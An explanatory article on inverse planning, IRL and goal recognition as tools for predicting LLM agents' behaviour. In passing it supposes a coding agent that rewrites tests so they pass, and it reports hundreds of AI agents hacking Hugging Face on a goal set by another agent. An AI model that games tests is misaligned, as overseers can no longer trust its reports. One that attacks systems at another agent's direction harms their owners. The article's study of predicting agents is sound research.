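# Testing whether rational-agent models predict the behaviour of LLM agents

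## What it means to predict an LLM agent from its goals

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions, such as running code, searching the web or booking a flight. People who rely on such agents want to know in advance what they will do. One old way to predict the behaviour of anything that acts is to work out its goals and assume it will keep pursuing them. A rational-agent model makes this idea precise by assuming that the agent chooses, perhaps with some error, the actions that best serve its goals given its beliefs. Inverse planning uses the same model to infer an agent's goals from its observed actions, and then predicts further actions from those goals.

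Predicting an LLM agent's behaviour from its goals may not work. Its training, its instructions and the software around it all shape what it does, and these influences may not add up to one stable goal. Experiments can settle whether such predictions work, but only after researchers define what the agent is, what it means for it to have a goal, and how to score a prediction.

### The parts of an LLM agent

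On its own, a language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (word or word-fragment) that could come next. Ordinary code wrapped around the model lets it act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a "harness". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms.

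A scaffold works in a loop. It sends the model a prompt that starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), followed by the user's request and a description of the available tools. If the reply contains a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format to run a named function, the scaffold runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop usually ends when the model replies without a tool call.

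The model retains nothing between calls. The agent's memory is whatever the scaffold puts back into the prompt, which includes the record of the run so far and perhaps notes or files from earlier runs. That record can grow long. According to OpenAI's description of its coding agent, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. That could exhaust the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, so something has to manage what stays in it.

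In an invented run, the system prompt tells the agent to book travel for a firm's staff and keep costs reasonable. An employee asks for a flight to Lisbon on Friday that lands before noon.

| Step | New information in the prompt | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt and the request | Search for Friday flights to Lisbon |
| 2 | Flight A: €92, lands 08:40. Flight B: €140, lands 11:15. Flight C: €75, lands 14:30 | Look up the baggage rules for flight A |
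| 3 | Cabin bag included | Book flight A |
| 4 | Confirmation and reference number | Tell the employee that the flight is booked |

A recorded sequence of observations and actions like this one is called a trajectory, and it is distinct from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

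At least three simple explanations fit the agent's choice of flight A: it is the cheapest flight that meets the request, it lands earliest, and it is the first acceptable flight on the list.

### Policies, beliefs and utilities

The standard terms for distinguishing such accounts come from economics and probability theory, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets them out for AI agents. The history $h$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far. A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after each history. Every agent has a policy, whatever goes on inside it, because a policy only describes behaviour.

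A belief is a probability distribution over facts that the agent cannot see directly, such as whether flight A still has seats. A utility function $u$ attaches a number to each outcome, or to each whole trajectory $\tau$, to express how much the agent wants it. The textbook rational agent then follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(\tau)],$$

that is, the policy with the highest expected utility. The expectation comes from the agent's own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Levine gives the case of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address: it sets the pizza down in traffic, though there is nothing wrong with its goal. So a goal alone predicts nothing until someone adds beliefs to it.

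We can't expect a real system to maximise strictly, since that would require unlimited computation and no mistakes. Many models relax this assumption with a Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are more probable.

Goal attribution is the claim that a particular goal explains and predicts a system's behaviour. It does not require the numbers in $u$ to appear anywhere inside the system. The goal also cannot be inferred from the training process. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with a numerical reward, but Levine warns that the trained agent often does not pursue that reward in use, especially where conditions differ from those in training. Behaviour is therefore an obvious place to look for evidence of the goal.

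### What justifies attributing a goal

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) is the classic defence of treating a system as if it had goals. Dennett distinguishes several strategies of prediction. From the physical stance, one predicts a system from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will behave as designed. This is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. When the design stance is impractical too, one can take the intentional stance. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as needed.

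Dennett justifies the intentional stance by its success in predicting behaviour. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, but it does not work. On his view, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a true believer, and no further fact is needed to make it one. His earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) required only that ascribed beliefs and desires explain and predict the behaviour at least sometimes.

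Philosophers call this family of views interpretationism. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to language models in 2025. Their formulation, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), is that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists what predicting well involves: accuracy, power (the attribution should predict a lot) and tractability (it should be simple enough to use).

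Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires a system ought to have, which for people include survival, food and comfort. An LLM has no such list, so Goldstein and Lederman suggest that its desires in a conversation are to be helpful, honest and harmless, the values that its later training aims to instil, plus whatever goals the prompt specifies. This is a usable starting point, though it takes the goals from what is known about training and prompts, whereas inverse planning infers them from the actions.

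Representationalists think successful prediction isn't enough to show that a system has beliefs or desires, so they also look for internal states that play those roles. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every successful prediction and still deny that the system believes anything. Researchers can still test the predictive claim without deciding what a belief is.

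A more practical difficulty is that it is easy to predict a system correctly by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett's own examples include a thermostat that turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough, and lightning that "wants" the best way to ground. Both descriptions predict correctly, but a one-line rule about temperature predicts the thermostat just as well. A goal attributed to an LLM agent should therefore predict something that a simpler account misses.

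It also helps to separate three questions: which goal an agent has, how strongly any goal governs what it does, and whether attributing that goal to it predicts new behaviour. The answers can diverge, as the booking agent shows.

To find out which goal the agent has, a researcher could give it a search in which the cheapest acceptable flight lands late and is listed last, so that choosing by price, arrival time or list order would lead to different bookings. If the agent turns out to favour price, it might still book the cheapest acceptable flight in 60% of searches or in 98%. The goal would be the same in both cases, but it would predict the agent's bookings much less reliably in the first. An agent that chooses by price in every flight search may also ignore price when booking hotels, in which case the attributed goal would fit the flight data but fail to predict the hotel bookings.

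Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour if its beliefs are unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI with a known goal and accurate beliefs about how its treatments affect the patients it has seen. These facts don't determine which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, because two models of the world fit everything observed so far but favour opposite treatments.

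### What "the agent" refers to

So far "the agent" has meant the whole working system, but studies attach goals to different things: the model (meaning its weights, the numbers learned in training), a single run, the character the model adopts during a run, or the model together with its scaffold.

A model's weights are a poor candidate for what has the goals if the same weights behave very differently in different contexts. According to Beckmann and Butlin, this is one reason the philosopher David Chalmers rejects them. Goldstein and Lederman likewise hold that beliefs and desires do not adequately predict a model's behaviour as a whole. Hardware is also a poor candidate, since one server handles many conversations at once and one conversation can pass through several servers. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers chooses virtual entities tied to the memory thread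 of a conversation. Such a thread continues even if the provider switches to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think the case is stronger for the "virtual instance", which is one model running on one conversation. The difference matters for predicting actions because a new model may well bring a new policy.

An agent's goals may also change within a single run. Language models can adopt personas, which are characters with their own values and traits. Models trained only to continue text already do something similar. In an example from Anthropic, such a model completes a story about two colleagues who want the same job, which requires modelling what each believes and wants. A chat model plays a helpful assistant by default, but a conversation can draw it away from that role. Beckmann and Butlin took the open model Qwen 3 32B through a conversation that leads it to describe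 itself as conscious. They then shifted the stored internal activity from the model's own earlier replies by about 15% towards the assistant character, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time before the shift and a "language model" every time after it. The experiment is preliminary and tested one model in conversation, not in tool use, but it gives a reason to doubt that a goal inferred from the first part of a long run will hold in the last part.

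The scaffold also affects which goals an agent appears to have. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work on the cooperative card game Hanabi in which explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. Someone watching only the bare model might have concluded that it had no interest in cooperating. Anthropic reports that scaffold design substantially affects how well long-running coding agents work, and one of its designs divides the job among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Such a system may seem to pursue a goal that none of these three components has on its own.

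Suppose an observer has watched a hundred runs of the booking agent and inferred that it prefers low prices. The preference might come from training, in which case it could show up in other products built on the same model. It might come from the line in the system prompt about reasonable costs, and disappear when someone deletes that line. Or the search tool might return only the three cheapest flights, so that the model never sees an expensive one. The hundred runs look much the same in all three cases, but the inference carries over to different new situations in each.

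In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent had supplied the goal. It would be a mistake to expect the same weights to pursue that goal in an unrelated task, but runs of one model do share whatever training put into the weights. Smolin and Wilder have measured how much beliefs differ between a model and its individual runs.

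### Scoring the predictions

Any set of actions fits some goal perfectly, if only a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. Such a fit teaches us nothing, so the test has to use held-out data, meaning behaviour that played no part in fitting the model. It matters a great deal how much the held-out cases differ from the fitted ones. They can be more flight searches, the same choice in different words, or another kind of task. Smolin and Wilder, for example, test their model on kinds of decision that were in the fitting data, on unfamiliar ways of framing a decision, and on unfamiliar subject areas.

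Since agents often behave differently when the same task is run again, a sensible prediction is a probability. Two scores are standard. If a predictor gives probability $q$ to an action, and $y$ is 1 when the agent takes it and 0 when it does not, then

- the Brier score is $(q - y)^2$;
- the log score is $-\ln q$ if the agent takes the action and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it does not.

Researchers average either score over all the cases, and lower is better for both (some authors flip the sign of the log score). If the agent really takes the action with probability $p$, stating $q = p$ gives the best expected score under both, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't help. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily, because it grows without limit as the probability given to the actual event approaches zero, whereas the Brier score for a single action never exceeds 1.

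A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 80% of the events it gives an 80% probability should happen. Calibration is separate from ranking, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases where the agent takes the action. A common measure of ranking is the concordance index. Among pairs made up of one case where the agent took the action and one where it did not, the index is the share in which the predictor gave the first case a higher probability, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

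This example shows how much a predictor's ranking and calibration can differ in quality. The task is to predict whether the agent will book the cheapest flight in each of twenty held-out searches. In ten searches the cheapest flight is convenient, and the agent books it eight times. In the other ten it has a long stopover, and the agent books it twice. The table compares three predictors.

| Predictor | Probability if convenient | Probability if long stopover | Concordance | Brier score | Log score |
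|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The overconfident predictor ranks the searches as well as the calibrated one, and the action it rates more likely is the right one in sixteen cases out of twenty. But its log score is worse than that of a predictor that always gives 50%, because each of the four times the agent takes the action it gave a 1% probability adds $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ to its total log loss. The Brier score penalises these errors less heavily, and on that measure it still beats the constant predictor. Someone who relied on its probabilities when deciding whether to let the agent book unsupervised would expect the agent to take the less likely action one time in a hundred, when it actually does so one time in five.

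Excess confidence accounts for $(0.99 - 0.80)^2 \approx 0.036$ of the overconfident predictor's Brier score of 0.196, and the agent's variability within each group of searches accounts for the remaining 0.160. If the agent would split eight to two on repeats of every single search, no predictor could be expected to score below 0.160, however accurately it modelled the agent's goals. This limit is the noise ceiling, the best score that the randomness in the behaviour allows.

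The constant predictor is perfectly calibrated, because the agent booked the cheapest flight in ten of the twenty searches. But it gives every search the same probability, so it can't help identify the searches in which the agent will book the cheapest flight. It serves as a baseline predictor, one that uses no inferred goal. Harder baselines to beat are predictions that the agent will repeat its last choice, follow its system prompt exactly, or take the first acceptable flight on the list. If "takes the first acceptable flight" scores as well on new searches as "keeps the price down", the inferred goal has added nothing to the prediction.

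## How inverse planning infers goals from actions

Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its actions, then uses that goal to assign probabilities to what the agent will do next. Both steps are needed before an inferred goal can be compared with a baseline, and both use a planner, a procedure that works out how well each action serves a given goal. The observer runs the planner once for each goal the agent might have, then checks which goals would have led to the actions the agent took.

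### The algorithm

1. List the candidate goals $g$. The inference can only choose among goals on this list.
2. Give each goal a prior probability $P(g)$, an estimate of how plausible it is before the agent has done anything. For an LLM agent, the system prompt is an obvious source.
3. For each goal, use the planner to compute a value $Q_g(s,a)$ for every action $a$ available in the agent's situation $s$. This is the utility the agent can expect, judged by goal $g$, if it takes the action and plans well afterwards.
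4. Turn these values into action probabilities with a Boltzmann policy.
5. Update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule: multiply its prior by the probability it gave to the observed actions, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior.
6. Predict the next action by averaging what the goals predict, weighted by the posterior.

In symbols, steps 4, 5 and 6 are

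$$\pi_g(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_g(a_i \mid s_i)$$

$$P(a_{t+1} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_g \pi_g(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\, P(g \mid a_{1:t})$$

The Boltzmann policy depends only on differences in value. If one of two actions is better by one unit, the agent picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β, so the observer can interpret the size of a unit only after choosing β. Because no action has zero probability, a single unexpected action can't rule out a goal, though an action far worse for that goal than the alternatives counts heavily against it.

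The averaging in step 6 matters for calibration. An observer who is 60% sure of one of two goals, but predicts as if it were certain, will be overconfident about the next action whenever the goals lead to different actions.

### A worked example: opening the test file

In an invented example, a coding agent faces a failing test suite. Its goal is either A, to repair the code, or B, to make the tests pass by any means, which could include rewriting them. The observer starts with a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The agent can first open either the test file or the source code, and it opens the test file. Opening the test file is worth one unit less than opening the source code if the goal is A, and one unit more if the goal is B.

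To also get a prediction, suppose the agent must next edit one of the two files. Under A, editing the test file is worth two units less than editing the code, and under B it is worth two units more.

| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening the test file under A | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Probability of opening the test file under B | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Posterior for A | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Predicted probability that the agent edits the test file | 0.30 | 0.69 |

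The prior odds on A are 9 to 1, and in this example the observed action multiplies them by $e^{-\beta}$. The odds become about 3.3 to 1 at β = 1 and about 0.45 to 1 at β = 3. The observer's best guess changes from A to B at β = ln 9, or about 2.2. One action at β = 3 shifts the odds as much as three independent actions of the same kind at β = 1.

So an observer who overestimates how reliably the agent picks the better action will draw conclusions that are too strong, even with the right list of goals, sensible priors and correct values.

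Suppose the scaffold instructs the agent to open the tests first in every run. The agent then opens the test file with probability 1 under either goal, so the two likelihoods cancel and the probability of A stays at 0.9. An observer who doesn't know about the instruction will still make the calculation in the table. More data makes this mistake worse. If that observer sees ten runs, assumes the agent has the same goal in all of them and uses β = 1, the posterior for B rises above 99.9%.

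### Bayesian inverse planning and human judgements

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed the algorithm as an account of how people infer each other's goals. Sixteen participants watched a small circle, described as an alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the model, the circle receives a penalty at every step until it reaches its goal, 1 for moving straight or standing still and √2 for moving diagonally. The value of an action is minus the expected total penalty for getting to the goal.

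Participants inferred the circle's goal partly from actions it could have taken but didn't. In one maze, a solid wall blocked the way, and while the circle moved round it, participants thought goals A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap and the circle still went round, they thought B less likely, since a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model also rates B less likely, because its planner assigns a high value to the unused shortcut when the goal is B.

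Baker and colleagues compared several assumptions about the circle's goals. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and then judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier point. The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Assumption about the circle | Ratings during the path | Ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
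| It has one final goal and perhaps a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Its goal is probably whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The heuristic in the last row uses only the latest step. It does almost as well as the best planning model, and the two make similar predictions on most paths. Their predictions differ in a small set of trials where the latest step was ambiguous and only the earlier path pointed to a goal. In those trials, people used the whole path and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equally likely. Showing that an inferred goal adds something for LLM agents will require such cases, because an average over ordinary cases can hide the difference.

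The fixed-goal model matched people's judgments best at β = 0.5, and the changing-goal model at β = 2. A model that allows only one fixed goal has to treat every detour as noise, so it needs a lower β. A low estimate of β may therefore mean that the agent is erratic, or that its real goal is missing from the model's list of possible goals.

The circle can see everything in these mazes, so the model does not have to represent beliefs. When the agent can't see everything, the planner has to compute values from the agent's beliefs, and the model has to use Bayes' rule to infer goals and beliefs together. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to anticipate another player's moves in a treasure hunt. It simulates what the other player will do under each possible goal, weights the simulations by the posterior, and keeps watching only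 while the expected information justifies another step of watching. Across 54 game levels, the number of steps the model watched correlated at 0.83 with the number people watched.

### Plan recognition as planning

AI researchers developed a similar method so they could recognise goals with existing planning software, without first compiling a library of every plan an agent might follow.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) accepts a goal as an explanation of the observed actions if at least one lowest-cost plan for that goal contains them in the right order, possibly with unobserved actions in between. In symbols, the condition is $c(G,O) = c(G)$, where $c(G,O)$ is the lowest cost of a plan for goal $G$ that includes the observations $O$ in order, and $c(G)$ is the lowest cost of any plan for $G$. The rule gives no probabilities and assumes that the agent always follows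 a lowest-cost plan.

The following year, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how this fails. An agent on an 11-by-11 grid wanders towards one of six goals and eventually reaches it, but its path isn't the cheapest way to any of the six. The strict rule eliminates all of them. Their new version compares the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions with the cheapest plan that does not, which they write as $\bar O$:

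$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O), \qquad P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta\,\Delta(G,O))}$$

Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a posterior. The method needs two runs of an ordinary planner for each goal.

After six steps of the grid walk, the lowest-cost route to goal A that includes those steps costs 11.2, and the lowest-cost route that avoids the observed sequence costs 8.1. The difference is 3.2, so if the agent's goal is A, it has taken a much costlier route than necessary. For goal C the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, the observed steps have a probability of 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C, so they are about 7.5 times as likely under C.

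The comparison with $c(G,\bar O)$ also favours goals that make the observed action necessary. Suppose an agent that can only move horizontally and vertically starts by going up, and all three candidate goals lie above it, one of them directly overhead. Going up is part of a shortest route to each goal, but only the goal directly overhead requires that first move. The agent could have reached either of the others by an equally short route that started sideways. The new method therefore ranks the goal overhead highest, while the strict rule ranks all three equally.

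The method compares only an optimal plan that contains the observed actions with an optimal plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good optimal plans and only one contains the observed actions, the method treats seeing and not seeing those actions as equally likely, though the odds should be three to one against seeing them. It also assumes that actions have certain effects and that the agent knows the initial state completely. These assumptions fit poorly for a coding agent opening an unfamiliar repository.

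Ramírez and Geffner tested their goal recogniser on six kinds of problem, including block stacking, logistics and intrusion detection. They generated plans for a hidden goal, some optimal and some not, and gave the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the actions in each plan. With an optimal planner, the hidden goal was always among the top-ranked goals when the recogniser received at least half of the actions.

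Faster planning made the inference less accurate on the hardest problems. In the block-stacking task, which had 20 candidate goals, the optimal planner took about 35 minutes per problem with every action visible and always ranked the hidden goal top or joint top. A fast planner that stopped at its first solution took under a minute and ranked the hidden goal top or joint top in 73% of cases. If the observer's planner misjudges how much effort a goal would take, that error carries over to the inferred goal. Some later versions deliberately limit the planner's search to model an agent that doesn't think far ahead.

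### Inverse reinforcement learning

Both methods described so far choose from a list of goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a whole reward function, which specifies how much each situation is worth to the agent. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) write in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* that goal inference usually explains a single episode as it unfolds, while most IRL works afterwards on a collection of expert demonstrations. For an LLM agent, those demonstrations would be a batch of recorded trajectories.

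Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the basic problem in 2000. Take a world with finitely many states and an agent whose policy is optimal. Which reward functions would make that policy optimal? Label the agent's chosen action in each state $a_1$. A list of rewards $R$, one per state, is a solution if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

$P_a$ is the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from one state to another, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. The inequality therefore requires the chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

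Setting every reward to zero satisfies this condition for any behaviour, which was an early sign of how weakly behaviour can constrain a goal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the chosen actions much better than the alternatives, and they penalised large rewards.

Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, drops the assumption of perfect choices. The researcher describes each trajectory $\tau$ by a list of features $f(\tau)$. For a coding agent these might be the number of test files changed, commands run and tests passing at the end. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$, and where actions have certain effects the model is

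$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau'))}.$$

Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average features in the data. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it adds the least structure beyond those averages. To fit the weights, one climbs the gradient of the log-likelihood,

$$\nabla_\theta = \bar f_{\text{observed}} - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f].$$

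If the agent changes test files more often than the model currently predicts, the fitting procedure increases the weight on that feature. Fitting stops when the predicted and observed averages agree.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) gives a Boltzmann policy over whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the size of the feature weights. It is closely related to plan recognition. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of a plan is proportional to $\exp(-\beta c)$, where $c$ is its cost, which is the maximum entropy model with cost as the only feature. IRL adds a way to learn from data how much each feature matters, but it needs more data and can only find preferences that the chosen features can express.

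### Letting a language model write the hypotheses

All these methods need someone to specify the goals, the available actions and how the world responds. This is easy for a maze but very hard for an agent with a web browser and a command line. Several groups have used a language model for part of this work, though they disagree about which part.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system called LAIP, in which an LLM proposes hypotheses about what someone wants and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

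In the first test of LAIP, a figure walks through several rooms until it can see a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, then turns back and eats at a Chinese restaurant, although a Mexican one is also open. This suggests that the figure likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Out of 20 hypotheses, LAIP running on GPT-4o gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when asked directly and 11.9% when told to reason step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the figure turned back anyway, LAIP lowered the probability to 0.3%.

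Doing the arithmetic outside the LLM mattered most for weaker models. Gelpí and colleagues ran seven LLMs on ten paths and compared the resulting posteriors with those of a hand-built optimal observer. When code applied Bayes' rule, the posteriors for all seven models correlated significantly with the observer's, and GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.94. When the LLMs had to compute the posteriors themselves from the same priors and likelihoods, only three of the seven showed a significant correlation.

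LAIP with GPT-4 correctly answered 67.5% of the questions on a benchmark about what a person searching an apartment is looking for. People scored 74.0%, and GPT-4 alone scored 34.0%. The gap between LAIP and GPT-4 alone was largest on questions in which the person's beliefs had just changed, where LAIP scored 80.4% and GPT-4 alone scored 2.7%.

LIRAS, described in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), instead uses an LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to turn a description of a situation and a series of images into a formal model of the world and of what the agent might want or believe. A conventional planner and a Bayesian inference engine do the rest of the computation, so the LLM never estimates how likely an action is. An earlier system, described in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023), worked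 from text alone. It used GPT-3.5 to translate 18 descriptions of a game show into code, and the combined system matched the judgements of 46 participants better than an LLM alone did.

LIRAS's correlations with people ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 across nine sets of human judgements about figures moving on grids. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that answered the questions directly, ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 and did slightly better than LIRAS on three of the nine sets. In an ablation, Gemini wrote the same formal model but then had to draw the inferences itself, and its correlations fell to between −0.11 and 0.57. So in this case the LLM could describe the problem well enough but lacked the ability to run the inference.

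One test changed a rule but kept the same images. A player in a maze heads for a particular blue key. If each key opens only one door, this move suggests the player wants gem B. When told that keys could be reused, people and LIRAS rated gems A and B about equally likely to be the goal, while the other models still rated B more likely. A planner helps here because a new rule changes the value of every action that depends on it.

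LIRAS still requires a description that spells out which actions are possible and what they do. It reads images one grid cell at a time and resamples its models until one runs without an error. Describing a repository, a browser and a dozen tools in this format would probably leave out much of what determines an LLM agent's behaviour.

The LLM has the narrowest role in CLIPS, which Zhi-Xuan and Ying's group built. A human and a robot share a task, and the human gives a short, often ambiguous instruction, such as asking for "the red key" when there are several red keys. CLIPS models the human's actions with a planner and a Boltzmann policy, using a range of possible values for β rather than a single value. The LLM only estimates how likely the human would be to give that instruction if they had a particular plan in mind.

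On 30 puzzles, for which the researchers scripted the human's moves and instruction, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. Human participants gave it 0.67, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that also reads images, gave it 0.29. CLIPS did worse with only one source of evidence, averaging 0.55 with the instruction and 0.31 with the actions. The benefit of combining them is encouraging for work on LLM agents, which usually produce text along with their tool calls, although an agent's remarks may not reflect its plans as closely as these instructions did.

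Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that the robot must not treat its own actions as evidence about the human's goal. If it did, it could notice that it had been standing idle and conclude that the human wanted something that required no help. The test-file example contains the same error, since it treats an action that another part of the system caused as evidence about the goal.

### Language models as goal recognisers

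A simpler option is to skip the planner and ask an LLM which goal in a list best fits the observed actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four standard planning domains, with an average of about 14 candidate goals. The prompts contained a formal description of the domain but no solved examples.

The study compared four LLMs with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The method finds each goal's landmarks and picks the goal with the largest share of them already observed. A recogniser could name several goals as joint favourites, so the study reports two scores. Accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among the favourites. Precision gives less credit for longer lists, so a correct answer that names four goals gets a quarter of the credit.

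| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 50% seen | Accuracy, 100% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

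GPT-OSS-20B appears more accurate than the landmark method when few actions are visible, but it named almost five goals per problem on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. The model's real strength is that it improved steadily as more actions became visible.

GPT-4o's accuracy was the same with a tenth of the actions as with all of them, as one would expect from an observer that has a prior and never updates it. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the experiments, fell in between. Qwen often returned nothing usable, so its scores are a poor measure of its ability to recognise goals.

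The prompt may have hurt some models' performance because it required scores before the explanation. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4o would do better if it could reason first. They also asked for probabilities that add up to 1 but evaluated only the answers each model rated most likely, so the results don't show whether the probabilities were calibrated. The written explanations give some reason to doubt that they were, because all the models were overconfident when they had seen few actions, and their scores often contradicted their reasoning.

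### Matching observers and predicting actors

Some of these studies judge the method by whether it finds the goal that produced the behaviour, and others by whether its inferences match those of human observers.

| Study | Whose behaviour | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Animated circles on paths that the researchers designed | People's ratings |
| Ramírez and Geffner | Plans generated for benchmark problems | The hidden goal |
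| Gelpí and colleagues on LAIP | Scripted figures, a person in an apartment, one LLM agent | An optimal observer; the true goal |
| Ying and colleagues on LIRAS | Figures moving on grids | People's ratings |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues on CLIPS | Scripted human characters in puzzles and household tasks | The true goal; people's ratings (puzzles only) |
| Gusmão and colleagues | Plans from benchmark problems | The hidden goal |

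The only LLM agent in the table appears in LAIP's last study. Gemma 2, a Google model, played an office worker called Alice, who chose something to eat in four scenes. In three of them, illness or a lack of options kept her from her favourite foods. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37.1% to two of her true preferences, compared with 4.7% from a direct prompt. The study illustrates well that circumstances, rather than preferences, can explain a choice, but it covers only four choices by one character, made in text and without tools.

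Agreement with human observers is good evidence of accuracy only if people are accurate about each other, and *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that they are. Liu, Geng and colleagues asked LLMs to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. The textbook rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the probability-weighted average payout. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. GPT-4o's predictions, made after step-by-step reasoning, correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only about 0.61 with what people chose.

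In a second task, the models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the ranking people had given, although the model was mediocre at predicting what people would choose themselves. Both rankings were close to what a rational model predicts, because people also tend to interpret the choices of others as if they were rational.

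This weakens the support that high correlations with human ratings seem to give inverse planning. The correlations show that the algorithm's inferences resemble those of people, who share its central assumption. How well the algorithm predicts an agent's behaviour depends on whether that assumption holds for the agent.

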